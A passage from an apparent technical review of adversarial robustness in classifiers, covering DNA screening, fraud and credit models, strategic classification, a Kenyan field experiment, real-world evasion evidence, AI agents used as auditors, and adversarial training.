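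An average across tools can also hide a weak one. Four tools that detected 99%, 99%, 99% and 91% of variants would average 97%, yet the last would miss nine times as many as each of the others. Someone trying to evade screening would look for a company that used the weakest tool, so a regulator or buyer would need the figure for each tool.

The team restricted access to its data, which Liu and colleagues did not do for their X-ray attacks. A public collection of undetected variants could help someone evade a company that had not installed the patches. When a malware researcher publishes altered files, antivirus companies add them to their signatures within days, but a single hazardous DNA order that gets through could do harm that a later patch would not undo. The restriction also means that fewer outsiders can repeat the test or check it for mistakes.

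### Who chooses the attacks

These four kinds of test differ most in who designs the attacks and what happens when new ones appear.

| Test | Who chooses the attacks | Does the test set change? |
|---|---|---|
| FATE MORPH | NIST, which collects morphs from many methods and withholds some of them | Yes, NIST adds new methods |
| Biometric standards | The testing laboratory, subject to minimum requirements | Laboratories can try new attacks in each test, but old results stay as they are |
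| X-Adv | The researchers, who designed objects to fool detectors | The published dataset is fixed |
| DNA screening | The team that also worked on the patches | The team retested the tools after repairs, within one project |

NIST is the most independent of these testers because it doesn't sell detectors. It also runs every program on the same photos, so its results are the best basis for comparing products. The laboratories that test to the biometric standards can probe each product's particular weaknesses, which NIST can't do with a fixed set of morphs. But vendors are these laboratories' customers, and the laboratories may differ in skill, so their passes are harder to compare. CEN's specification is partly meant to make their work more consistent.

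In the DNA study, attackers and defenders worked on the same team, which made repairs possible before publication but also meant that the people who designed the attacks helped decide when the repair was good enough. A separate group using different design software could test the patched tools more rigorously. For passport photos, NIST could similarly have a second team make morphs against each detector, although the results would then depend partly on how much effort the team put into each detector.

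## How well do fraud and credit classifiers withstand manipulation?

A payment or loan application reaches the classifier as one row of a table, so a tester can try to fool the classifier by changing numbers, without having to build an object as they would for a baggage scanner. However, most combinations of numbers make no sense as a financial record, and applicants cannot change many of the values in their own records.

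### What makes a record valid

Suppose a lender offers 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. With loan amount *A*, monthly interest rate *r* and term *t* in months, the monthly instalment is:

instalment = *A* · *r*(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> / [(1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup> − 1]

This gives an instalment of about 332. If smaller instalments improve the classifier's score, an attack might lower only the instalment, to 300. The instalment would then no longer match the other fields, and the lender's software could reject the record before the classifier scores it. A real applicant could get an instalment of 300 by borrowing about 9,030 instead, or one of about 222 by asking for 60 months. Those records are valid, but the change in amount or term may worsen the applicant's score.

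Other fields constrain each other more simply. For example, nobody can have more open accounts than total accounts. Software usually stores a category such as card type as several columns, with a 1 in one column and 0 in the rest (*one-hot encoding*). A gradient-based attack can easily produce an impossible card that is 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard.

Applicants also control only some of the fields. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) add in *TabularBench* that lenders often calculate further features from an applicant's answers without telling the applicant. One false answer may therefore change several of the classifier's inputs, much as code added to an app can bring unwanted features with it.

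Because fraud is rare, the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) is a better measure than accuracy. Many companies use gradient-boosted decision trees, such as XGBoost, so a test that covers only neural networks leaves out many of the models banks use.

### Constraints during the search or after it

A tester can ignore the constraints while searching and then discard the invalid records, or enforce the constraints throughout the search. Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much this choice matters. It has four public datasets: the 284,807 card payments described earlier, 590,540 online payments (IEEE-CIS), 1.3 million simulated card payments (Sparkov), and 1.3 million loans from Lending Club, a fifth of which ended in default. The models are a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression.

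The main attack was CAPGD, a version of PGD for tables, which took ten steps against the neural network. It could move each numerical field by at most 0.1 of that field's standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues ran it under three protocols:

- **Unconstrained.** The attack can produce any record within the budget, valid or not.
- **Filtered.** The attack is the same, but software discards the invalid records afterwards.
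- **Enforced.** Software repairs the record after every step, for example by recalculating the instalment, and the search continues from the repaired record. A stricter version also freezes the fields that an attacker could not change.

The table gives the average number of valid records that changed the model's prediction, over three runs:

| Dataset | Filtered | Enforced | Enforced, with fields frozen |
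|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On the Lending Club data, a tester who ran an unconstrained search and then filtered out invalid loans would have found fewer than four successful attacks, while a tester who enforced the constraints during the search would have found thousands against the same model. The unconstrained search changes every field in whatever direction helps the attack, including the instalment. Almost any change to the instalment alone breaks the formula that links it to other fields, so the filter discards nearly everything, even where a consistent set of changes would have worked just as well. A low count after filtering therefore mostly shows that the attack was bad at producing valid loans.

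Freezing the lender's fields raised the number of valid records that changed the model's prediction. In the basic enforced version, about 73% of the changed predictions came from valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed predictions in all. Freezing left that total almost the same but made every record valid, probably because frozen fields, such as the numbers of open and total accounts, could no longer contradict each other. The fields that borrowers control were therefore enough to change the model's predictions.

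On the IEEE-CIS payments, freezing fields had the opposite effect and cut the count from 93.7 to 4.3. The model there relied heavily on information that a fraudster cannot edit. A bank can make a classifier harder to manipulate by designing it to get most of its evidence from fields outside the customer's control.

The IEEE-CIS result probably overstates the model's robustness. With a budget of 0.1, the simulated attacker can lower a category's column only from 1 to 0.9, and the repair step then rounds it back to 1. The attacker could therefore never switch to another type of card, which a real fraudster with several stolen cards could do easily.

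The counts have another weakness. They include every changed prediction, so some of the 2,832.3 may be sound loans that the model newly marked as likely defaults, and no borrower would want that. The PR AUC gives another view of the damage:

| Neural network's PR AUC | Lending Club | IEEE-CIS | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered records | 0.308 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| Unconstrained attack | 0.105 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
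| Filtered | 0.306 | 0.433 | 0.626 |
| Enforced, with fields frozen | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.501 |
| The same attack after adversarial training | 0.316 | 0.453 | 0.577 |

When a fifth of loans default, random scores would give a PR AUC of about 0.20, and the lowest possible value is about 0.11. The attack on the Lending Club model reduced its PR AUC to that minimum, so it made almost every bad loan look safer than almost every good one. The filtered figures for IEEE-CIS and Sparkov are identical to those for unaltered records because no successful attack survived the filter. Reading them as robustness scores would wrongly suggest that the attack did no harm.

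The card payment data served as a control. The company that released it had already converted most of the fields into anonymized combinations, so there were no meaningful constraints to enforce and filtering had no effect.

### Rankings and defences

The protocol can also change which model looks most robust. Zeng and colleagues compared the neural network, XGBoost and the ensemble using Square Attack, which needs only a model's scores. On the IEEE-CIS payments, the neural network was the most robust of the three under the unconstrained attack and XGBoost the least. After filtering, the ranking reversed. On the Lending Club loans, XGBoost was the most robust before filtering and the ensemble was the most robust after.

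Neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a model. The unconstrained ranking favors models that resist impossible records, while the filtered one largely reflects how the models perform on ordinary data. On the Lending Club loans, the ensemble had a better filtered PR AUC than XGBoost (0.367 against 0.360), but it had 2,836.3 changed predictions in the test, compared with only 290.3 for XGBoost. A useful comparison would require the attack on every model to respect the constraints, and the rankings include no such comparison.

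XGBoost's apparent robustness may also depend on the attack. On the card payments, its PR AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change that flips a decision instead of staying within a fixed limit, so it may have altered the payments more. Still, a bank that had tested only with Square Attack would have had little warning that another attack could be so effective.

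Adversarial training was the most effective defence for the neural network on the three datasets with constraints. On Lending Club, it raised the PR AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the undefended model's score on unaltered loans. But Zeng and colleagues trained and tested the network with the same kind of attack at the same strength. Malware detectors trained against one attack gained no protection from another, so a lender would want to see how the defence performs against a different attack before relying on it.

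Another defence clipped any value more than three standard deviations from the average. It did not help on Lending Club and worsened the scores on the other datasets. An attack that moves each field by a tenth of a standard deviation will rarely produce a value extreme enough to clip. The ensemble scored 0.794 on the card payments, compared with 0.598 for the neural network, but only 0.030 on IEEE-CIS.

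### An earlier test of five uses

TabularBench, published two years earlier, covers more kinds of neural network and more subjects but leaves out tree models. Simonetto and colleagues evaluated over 200 models on five tasks: scoring credit with Lending Club loans, and detecting botnet traffic, phishing addresses, malware and patients at risk of dying in intensive care.

The attack uses two methods, CAPGD and MOEVA. CAPGD runs first because it is faster. It follows the gradient while correcting or penalising broken constraints. MOEVA is a genetic algorithm and needs no gradient. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects for those that fool the model, stay close to the original and break few constraints. With the standard settings, it generates 100 new records in each of 100 rounds.

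The attack targeted only the class that somebody would want to disguise. For loans, the figures below are therefore detection rates for borrowers who did not repay:

| Neural network | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
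| VIME | 67.0% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, the five networks scored within about three percentage points of each other on unaltered loans. Under attack, four of them caught fewer than 8% of bad loans, while STG caught more than half. STG had the lowest score on unaltered loans, so a lender who chose by that score would have rejected it.

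Adversarial training almost completely restored the performance of two networks but ruined that of two others. After this training, TabNet approved every bad loan in the test. On the intensive-care data, its detection rate rose from 79.8% to 98.4%, but possibly only because it flagged nearly every patient.

Simonetto and colleagues also trained on synthetic records made by six methods. No method was best in all 20 comparisons, but the simplest, Cutmix, was best in 7. It creates a new record by taking half the fields from one record and half from another of the same class. Combining synthetic data with adversarial training often gave more robust classifiers as the attack got stronger. At ten times the usual attack budget, TabNet trained with both still caught more than 40% of phishing addresses, while TabNet with adversarial training alone caught none.

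For models with ordinary training, robustness to an unconstrained attack did not predict robustness to a constrained one. FraudBench later found the same result in finance, so the conclusion doesn't depend on one team's software or one kind of network.

The malware results should be read with more caution. Every network caught at least 92% of malware under attack, with or without adversarial training, but in other studies altered programs regularly evade malware detectors. Each malware record has 24,222 features, most of them subject to constraints, and an altered record that breaks a constraint counts as a failed attack in the benchmark. It seems more likely that the attack could not find valid changes within its small budget than that all five networks were robust.

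### When applicants respond to a published rule

Both benchmarks limit how far an attacker can change an input, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their limit does not represent how hard a change would be for a real attacker. Two changes of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. For example, an applicant can overstate their income in a few seconds but may need a year to build up savings.

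Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, replaced distance with cost. In their model, a lender publishes a classifier *f* that gives +1 to applicants it accepts and −1 to those it refuses. An applicant with record *x* can change it to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from refusal to acceptance is worth 2, so a refused applicant changes their record only if some accepted record *y* satisfies:

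*c*(*x*, *y*) < 2

The lender wants its final decision to be right for the applicant's original record. Because the lender has to commit to a rule before applicants respond to it, it should choose one that will work well after they have responded.

Suppose people who make at least 20 mobile payments a month repay their loans and others do not. An applicant can fake a payment by sending money to a friend who sends it back, and each fake payment costs 0.25 in trouble and fees. It is worth faking as many as seven payments, which cost 1.75 in total, but not eight, which cost 2.

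| Genuine payments | Minimum of 20, nobody responds | Minimum of 20, applicants respond | Minimum of 27, applicants respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 13 | Refused | Fakes 7, accepted | Refused |
| 19 | Refused | Fakes 1, accepted | Refused |
| 20 | Accepted | Accepted | Fakes 7, accepted |
| 30 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Raising the minimum to 27 makes every decision correct again, even though everyone knows the rule. But good borrowers with 20 to 26 payments now have to fake some to get the loan they deserve.

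This works only because faking a payment costs every applicant the same. If good software let one applicant fake payments for 0.1 each, they could add 19 and reach the minimum of 27 with 8 genuine payments. A less practised applicant, for whom each fake cost 0.5, could add only 3, and so would be refused even with 20 genuine payments. No minimum would accept the second applicant and refuse the first. The score would measure skill at faking payments as well as ability to repay.

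Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn nearly optimal rules when the cost of changing a record is roughly the value of the new record minus the value of the old one. For general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding rules that are merely better than their close neighbours, under a similar assumption. A lender may still be able to find a decent rule for its own customers despite both hardness results.

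Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, and even when they had somewhat misjudged how hard gaming was for the spammers.

A lender can also deter cheating by auditing applications. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as missing from this theory. In the example, if the lender audited one application in 20 and could impose a penalty worth 40 on anyone it caught with fake payments, the expected penalty would be 2, enough to deter everyone.

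### Gaming and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge each decision by the applicant's original record, so their model assumes that changing the record never makes an applicant better qualified. Their example is a school that favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents could fill an attic with unread books without making their child any better prepared.

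Some changes people make to improve their scores also alter what the classifier is meant to predict. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, mention an exam that leads students to study, which raises their knowledge along with their scores. A school would be wrong to correct for that. In lending, a classifier that looks only at the balance on the day of the application cannot distinguish somebody who has paid off a debt from somebody who has moved it to a relative's account for a week. A lender that hardened its model against both changes would penalize applicants who had become better borrowers.

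Lenders can partly avoid this by choosing what to measure. A year's average balance is harder to fake than a single day's, and someone who keeps debts low for a year may really be a safer customer. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, worked out when a rule can get people to put effort into improving instead of gaming. They found that whenever any reasonable rule can do this, a simple linear one can too.

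### An experiment in Kenya

To apply the theory, a lender needs to know how much each kind of manipulation costs applicants. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured these costs with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, then tested rules that took those costs into account. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that use phone records to predict whether they will repay. The researchers built a similar app, which recorded more than 1,000 features of how people used their phones, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid rewards instead.

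For the first few weeks, the app either recorded people's normal behaviour or paid them to change one behaviour. For example, it might offer 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call that week. How much people changed a behaviour when paid showed how hard it was to manipulate. Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing messages easier than incoming ones. Somebody at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as somebody at the 10th.

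Björkegren and colleagues assumed that each extra change is harder than the last. If a rule pays β for each action and the cost of changing a behaviour by Δ is ½*c*Δ², the most profitable change is:

Δ = β / *c*

Under one standard rule for guessing who had a high income, people earned 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and lost 0.395 cents for each text sent. The estimated costs of changing behavior were 0.48 for calls and 0.035 for texts, so an average person would make about 1 extra call but send 11 fewer texts. The *strategy-robust* rule, which accounted for this response, cut the deduction to 0.107 cents per text, so the same person would send only about 3 fewer.

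Manipulation does damage because people change their behaviour by different amounts. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the researchers could compensate by adjusting the rule's fixed payment, but one participant may send 20 fewer and another 5 fewer for reasons unrelated to income. The robust rule therefore gives less weight to behaviours that some people can manipulate much more easily than others.

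In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they had a characteristic such as high income or high intelligence. The researchers randomly assigned each person a standard or robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or explained it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives an example: 200 shillings, plus 5 for every 10 calls made, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, with a further deduction for evening texts. Participants also got a calculator that showed what they would earn.

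The table shows the typical error across all the characteristics, meaning the gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if it had known the truth about them:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no incentive | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Incentive, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Incentive, rule explained | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The standard rule was slightly better on normal behaviour, which is all an ordinary test would measure. Explaining it to participants raised its error by 23%. The robust rule's error when explained was only 9.3% higher than the standard rule's when kept secret. When both rules were explained, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.495).

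In this experiment, secrecy protected the standard rule. When people knew only what the app was trying to guess, they often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. But each secret rule lasted only a week, and once participants had seen the rule for a characteristic, they never faced a secret challenge about it. Borrowers who use the same app for years can share what they know and learn from each refusal.

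Regular retraining is the usual alternative, but it can fail badly. Björkegren and colleagues chose the settings of one simulation to show how much damage manipulation can do. In it, a standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining on the new behaviour reduced the error to about 1,490, but the next round took it back to about 4,200, and the rule kept swinging, as Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter had. The robust rule's error was about 7. In another simulation, based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds before getting worse again.

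The experiment is better evidence about people's behaviour than either benchmark, because real participants decided what to change and had money at stake. It is weaker evidence of how well a lender's model would do. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so even the best rule made large errors, and each rule used at most three features so that participants could understand it. The cost estimates also predicted that explaining the standard rules would raise the error to $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. The prediction for the robust rules, $4.02, was close.

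Participants also risked nothing by gaming the rule, and many had only a few dollars to gain. A borrower who games a credit score still owes the money, which might make ordinary people more careful. That debt would not deter somebody who never intended to repay. The costs measured in Nairobi come from ordinary phone users, not professional fraudsters.

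## Do real attackers use these methods?

The participants in the Kenyan experiment read a rule, tried some numbers in a calculator and sent fewer texts, all without computing a gradient. Most of the attacks on classifiers described so far came from researchers, who had search programs and often a full copy of the model. There is little evidence that criminals use such methods, but plenty of evidence that they evade classifiers by simpler means.

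### Phishing pages, a spam filter and a contest

At a research seminar on machine-learning security in July 2022, several people from industry said that "real attackers guess". In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

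They also got data from a security company's working phishing detector. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that many such detectors check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's site, because lists of known phishing pages cannot keep up. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were simply unlike anything in the training data.

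Two researchers then tried to infer how the attackers had evaded the detector on 100 phishing pages. According to *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), the tricks they identified included blurring the logo (23 pages), cropping (20) and leaving out the logo (13). Apruzzese and colleagues note that people have known about such techniques for decades.

Facebook's spam filter shows why a query-based search may fail against a whole system. The filter has four layers, and the upper ones block attacks that rely on volume, such as repeated queries. Deep learning is mostly useful in the last layer, which few events reach. HopSkipJump, a query-based attack, needs a clear yes or no for each small change, and a spammer may not get one because the filter combines the results of several layers and does not answer instantly.

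In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past detectors they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A real phisher might well prefer the faster method, so query counts alone are a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

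### Surveys of practitioners

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey about attacks, answered by 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 had seen somebody circumvent an AI system, but only three described evasion. Two of these three cases involved driverless cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third involved job seekers who sent in many applications to find out what worked.

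Elsewhere in the survey, a respondent described users who tried different comments to see which triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, a manual form of black-box search, and then shared what they learned.

A year later, the researchers asked 271 practitioners how much access outsiders had to their models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, found that only 4.1% gave outsiders what a white-box attack requires, namely the model itself and a way to submit inputs. When they dropped the requirement for access to the model, the share rose to 34.6%. They also compared the number of queries that practitioners allowed with the number that 11 published black-box attacks needed:

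| Queries allowed or needed | Practitioners who allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Most of the attacks need a few hundred queries, but most systems allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

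These figures measure access, not whether an attack would succeed. They may also leave out some of the most likely attackers. The questionnaire defined outsiders as people who were neither employees nor clients of the company, so a clinic that bills an insurer might not be counted in the 34.6%. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher because practitioners could report only the channels they knew about.

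### When a robust model is worth having

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should try cheaper controls before they pay for a robust model. Their argument starts from a simple calculation. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of all inputs that are attacks and *z* the accuracy that a company gives up by choosing a robust model. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when:

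*z* = *Ap*

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. Robust models often lose more than those 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

The result changes a great deal if a successful attack costs more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs *k* times as much, the same equation gives:

*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

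When *k* is 10, the robust model needs to be only 86.3% accurate. Raff and colleagues themselves say that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A borrower approved by mistake may repay the loan, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

A company can instead make attacks rarer or less useful. It can require a verified account before returning any prediction, add rules that don't depend on the model, or retrain the model regularly so that an attack soon stops working. It can also have experts check a random sample of decisions to estimate an upper limit on how common undetected attacks are. If they check 1,000 decisions and find no attacks, *p* is probably below about 0.3%. That works only if the experts can recognise an attack, and the radiologists who looked for forged mammograms often could not.

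Some attackers also have easier options. Malware authors, for example, can use off-the-shelf "packing" tools that disguise a program's contents. But Raff and colleagues expect that attacking the model will eventually become the easiest option if companies fix everything else.

### Intruders who cannot see the answer

The argument that real attackers don't use gradient attacks is especially strong for network intrusion detectors, which monitor an organisation's traffic and alert its staff to possible break-ins. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023; revised March 2026) identifies lack of access as the main obstacle. Alerts go to the defender, so an outsider sees neither the detector's score nor its decision.

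The attacker also has to alter real traffic. Making one packet larger raises the maximum packet length, but it also raises the average and the total. The altered traffic must still do its harm, and the change must still be present after the traffic is converted into features. The attacker's remaining options are blind changes, which give inconsistent results, and transfer attacks from a substitute model trained on similar traffic. elShehaby and Matrawy also found that regular retraining on recent traffic can weaken attacks, even when the training data contains no evading inputs.

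This does not rule out every attacker. If the organisation uses a commercial detector, an intruder may be able to buy a copy and test traffic against it in private.

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) went on to test about 2,200 configurations, looking for detectors that resist gradient attacks without any special defence. A small network with one hidden layer and 30 features kept the average attack success rate below 30% at the largest budget. Deeper networks that used more features had rates above 50%, even after adversarial training.

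However, they attribute much of the benefit to gradient masking. The small network's units output zero for any negative input, so the gradient there is also zero. All the attacks in the comparison used gradients, so their low success rate may mean only that they had no gradient to follow. Square Attack or a transfer attack would be a better test. The result also has limited practical use if, as elShehaby and Matrawy say, real intruders rarely have access to gradients.

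### Attacks that nobody records

The phishing study sampled only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it excluded pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless, which is the result a careful attacker would aim for. Incident databases have a similar gap because companies cannot report attacks they do not notice.

Even when investigators have a phishing page, they may not be able to tell how it was made. A phisher could have blurred a logo on a hunch, or run a program that tried a thousand blurs and kept the best. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty: "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients… but we cannot prove it (yet)". The absence of recorded cases is therefore weaker evidence against hidden gradient attacks than it first appears, though this doesn't show that such attacks are common.

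Gradient tests can be useful even if real attackers never compute gradients. In their work on Gmail's file-type model, Nasr and colleagues point out that an attacker could run much the same search by making random changes and keeping the best one. This cruder search might find the same weaknesses, but more slowly.

That defence of gradient tests holds only when the tester and the attacker can make the same changes. A gradient attack may find a weakness that nobody can use, and can miss what attackers actually do. Removing a logo changes its pixels by far more than a limit of 8/255 allows, so a detector could do well against PGD and still fail on a page with no logo.

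### Deepfakes in identity checks

The best-documented evasion outside research involves fake identities. On November 13, 2024, FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert about deepfakes aimed at financial institutions. According to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN issues alert on deepfakes targeting financial institutions*, banks reported more suspected cases from 2023 onwards, particularly fake identity documents. Consumer Finance Monitor (2024) adds that fraudsters used low-cost generative AI tools to open accounts and move money through them.

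The alert is good evidence that criminals attack identity checks and that they use AI to do it. It doesn't show how often classifiers were fooled, because the banks reported suspicions, a check may involve staff as well as software, and fakes that nobody noticed went unreported. It also gives no evidence that anyone calculated how to fool a particular model, since a deepfake can work simply by looking like a real face or document.

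The losses can still be large. Raff and colleagues describe a case in which fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition, then issued false invoices worth $77 million. The researchers suggest that the office could have required people to register in person and given each person a cryptographic key. That would have stopped most such fraud without a better face model, but every honest user would have had to visit the office.

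### Have AI agents made evasion cheaper?

AI agents, which write and run code on their own, could reduce the expert time an attack takes. The best direct evidence from 2026 comes from testing rather than crime. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026), three language models each carried out 18 security audits of classifiers that diagnosed breast cancer from cell measurements or predicted deaths in intensive care.

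For each audit, the agent received the classifier, the patient data and written instructions, and could run up to 40 commands. It had to write code for four tests: an FGSM attack, a walk from one patient's record towards the decision boundary, an attempt to infer which patients were in the training data, and a check on whether the predicted probabilities were accurate. It then combined the results into a score from 0 to 100. An audit succeeded if the score was within 5 points of a reference answer and each part was within 0.10.

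| Model | Successful audits | Total charge | Charge per successful audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 | $0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 | $0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 | $2.45 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 could audit all six classifiers in about 25 minutes. Eniolade says a manual audit takes weeks, but did not time one. Newer models would probably do at least as well.

The instructions included pseudocode for every attack, so the study measured how reliably the agents could turn a known method into working code, not whether they could discover one. It covered only simple classifiers with 8 or 30 features, and no neural networks.

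An audit can also give false reassurance, even when the agent running it follows the instructions perfectly. Two of the classifiers were tree models hardened with adversarial training, and both got a perfect score for resisting FGSM. But FGSM needs a gradient, and tree models have no useful one, so the agent took one from a substitute model. Eniolade acknowledges that the result could mean either that the classifiers were robust or that the substitute was misleading. One of the two scored 90 overall, high enough to be judged ready for use.

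An attacker with the same files could presumably give an agent the same instructions, but most attackers have neither the model nor the patient data. Agents also don't reduce the penalty for a flagged query, although they might help an attacker replace a blocked account.

The saving is likely to be greatest where expert labour is the main expense. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious signature, not the optimisation. Agents are good at this kind of software engineering, so they may help criminals more than a better gradient method would. Eniolade's study did not test this, and the FinCEN alert concerns tools that generate fake media, not agents that search for a classifier's mistakes.

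### Choosing the attacker to test against

A hospital that uses a classifier to screen its own patients should first test ordinary variation, such as blur and different scanners, because few people would gain from fooling it. When an insurer pays according to a classifier's output, the most likely attacker is a provider who already knows how to choose profitable billing codes and can choose among real images in the same way. To test for this, the insurer could give clinicians genuine images, let them crop, rotate and select, and allow a realistic number of submissions. White-box PGD takes little enough compute to run as well, but the insurer should not base its decision mainly on the result unless outsiders can get the model.

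In security, the right threat model depends mostly on whether the attacker can own a copy of the filter. Antivirus programs and browser filters run on customers' computers, so testers should assume that attackers have full knowledge and unlimited private attempts. Researchers showed why by extracting strings that the antivirus product Cylance treated as signs of a harmless program and adding them to malware. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the few workable remedies in this case. For a network detector that outsiders cannot query, testers learn more from trying blind changes and transfer attacks on real traffic. For DNA screening, they should assume a stronger attacker than past incidents suggest, because a single missed order could do irreversible harm.

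**Finance.** Raff and colleagues list banks among the institutions under continuous threat, since a successful attack pays so well. The attacker usually has no copy of the model and gets only a few attempts per account, so a test that allows thousands of queries is unrealistic. But fraudsters can open many accounts and share what they learn, so the test should limit the whole group's attempts. It should let them submit false documents, stolen identities and deepfakes as well as altered numbers, and require every record to pass the bank's other checks. A white-box test is still useful for estimating the damage a dishonest employee or a leaked model could do.

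## Which defences have survived testing?

Several defences have stopped the attacks they were designed for, but few have stopped many others. The firmest results come from malware detectors whose score cannot fall when content is added to a file, although these detectors do worse on unaltered files. Training a model on attacks can be used with more kinds of data, but it often protects only against attacks similar to those used in training.

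### Training against the worst case

An attacker looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. Adversarial training puts this search inside the training of the model, which makes it a *min-max problem*:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*) ~ *D*</sub> [ max<sub>δ ∈ S</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

E stands for the average over the training data *D*. The inner part is the attacker's problem: with the model fixed, find the worst permitted change to each item. The outer part is the engineer's problem: choose the parameters θ that keep the loss low even then. In practice, the software alternates between the two:

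1. Take a batch of training items.
2. Run an attack such as PGD on them, or only on the harmful ones, against the current model.
3. Put the altered items in the batch with their true labels.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the batch.
5. Take the next batch and attack the adjusted model.

The attack has to start again each time because every adjustment can create new weaknesses.

Each PGD step needs its own gradient calculation, so running a 20-step attack on every item makes training roughly 20 times slower. Adversarial training may also make the model less accurate on ordinary items. It prepares the model only for changes that the inner search finds, so a weak attack or a badly chosen set *S* leaves the model vulnerable to other changes.

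### When realistic examples help

Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors to find out what makes adversarial training succeed. Their framework, Rubik, varies the apps, the features, the type of model and the attack used in training. Two of the attacks, PGD and JSMA, follow gradients and may produce lists of features that no working app could have. The other two add code from real harmless apps. PK-Greedy, from Pierazzi and colleagues, chooses the code with full knowledge of the model, while EvadeDroid works by trial and error without access to the model's internals.

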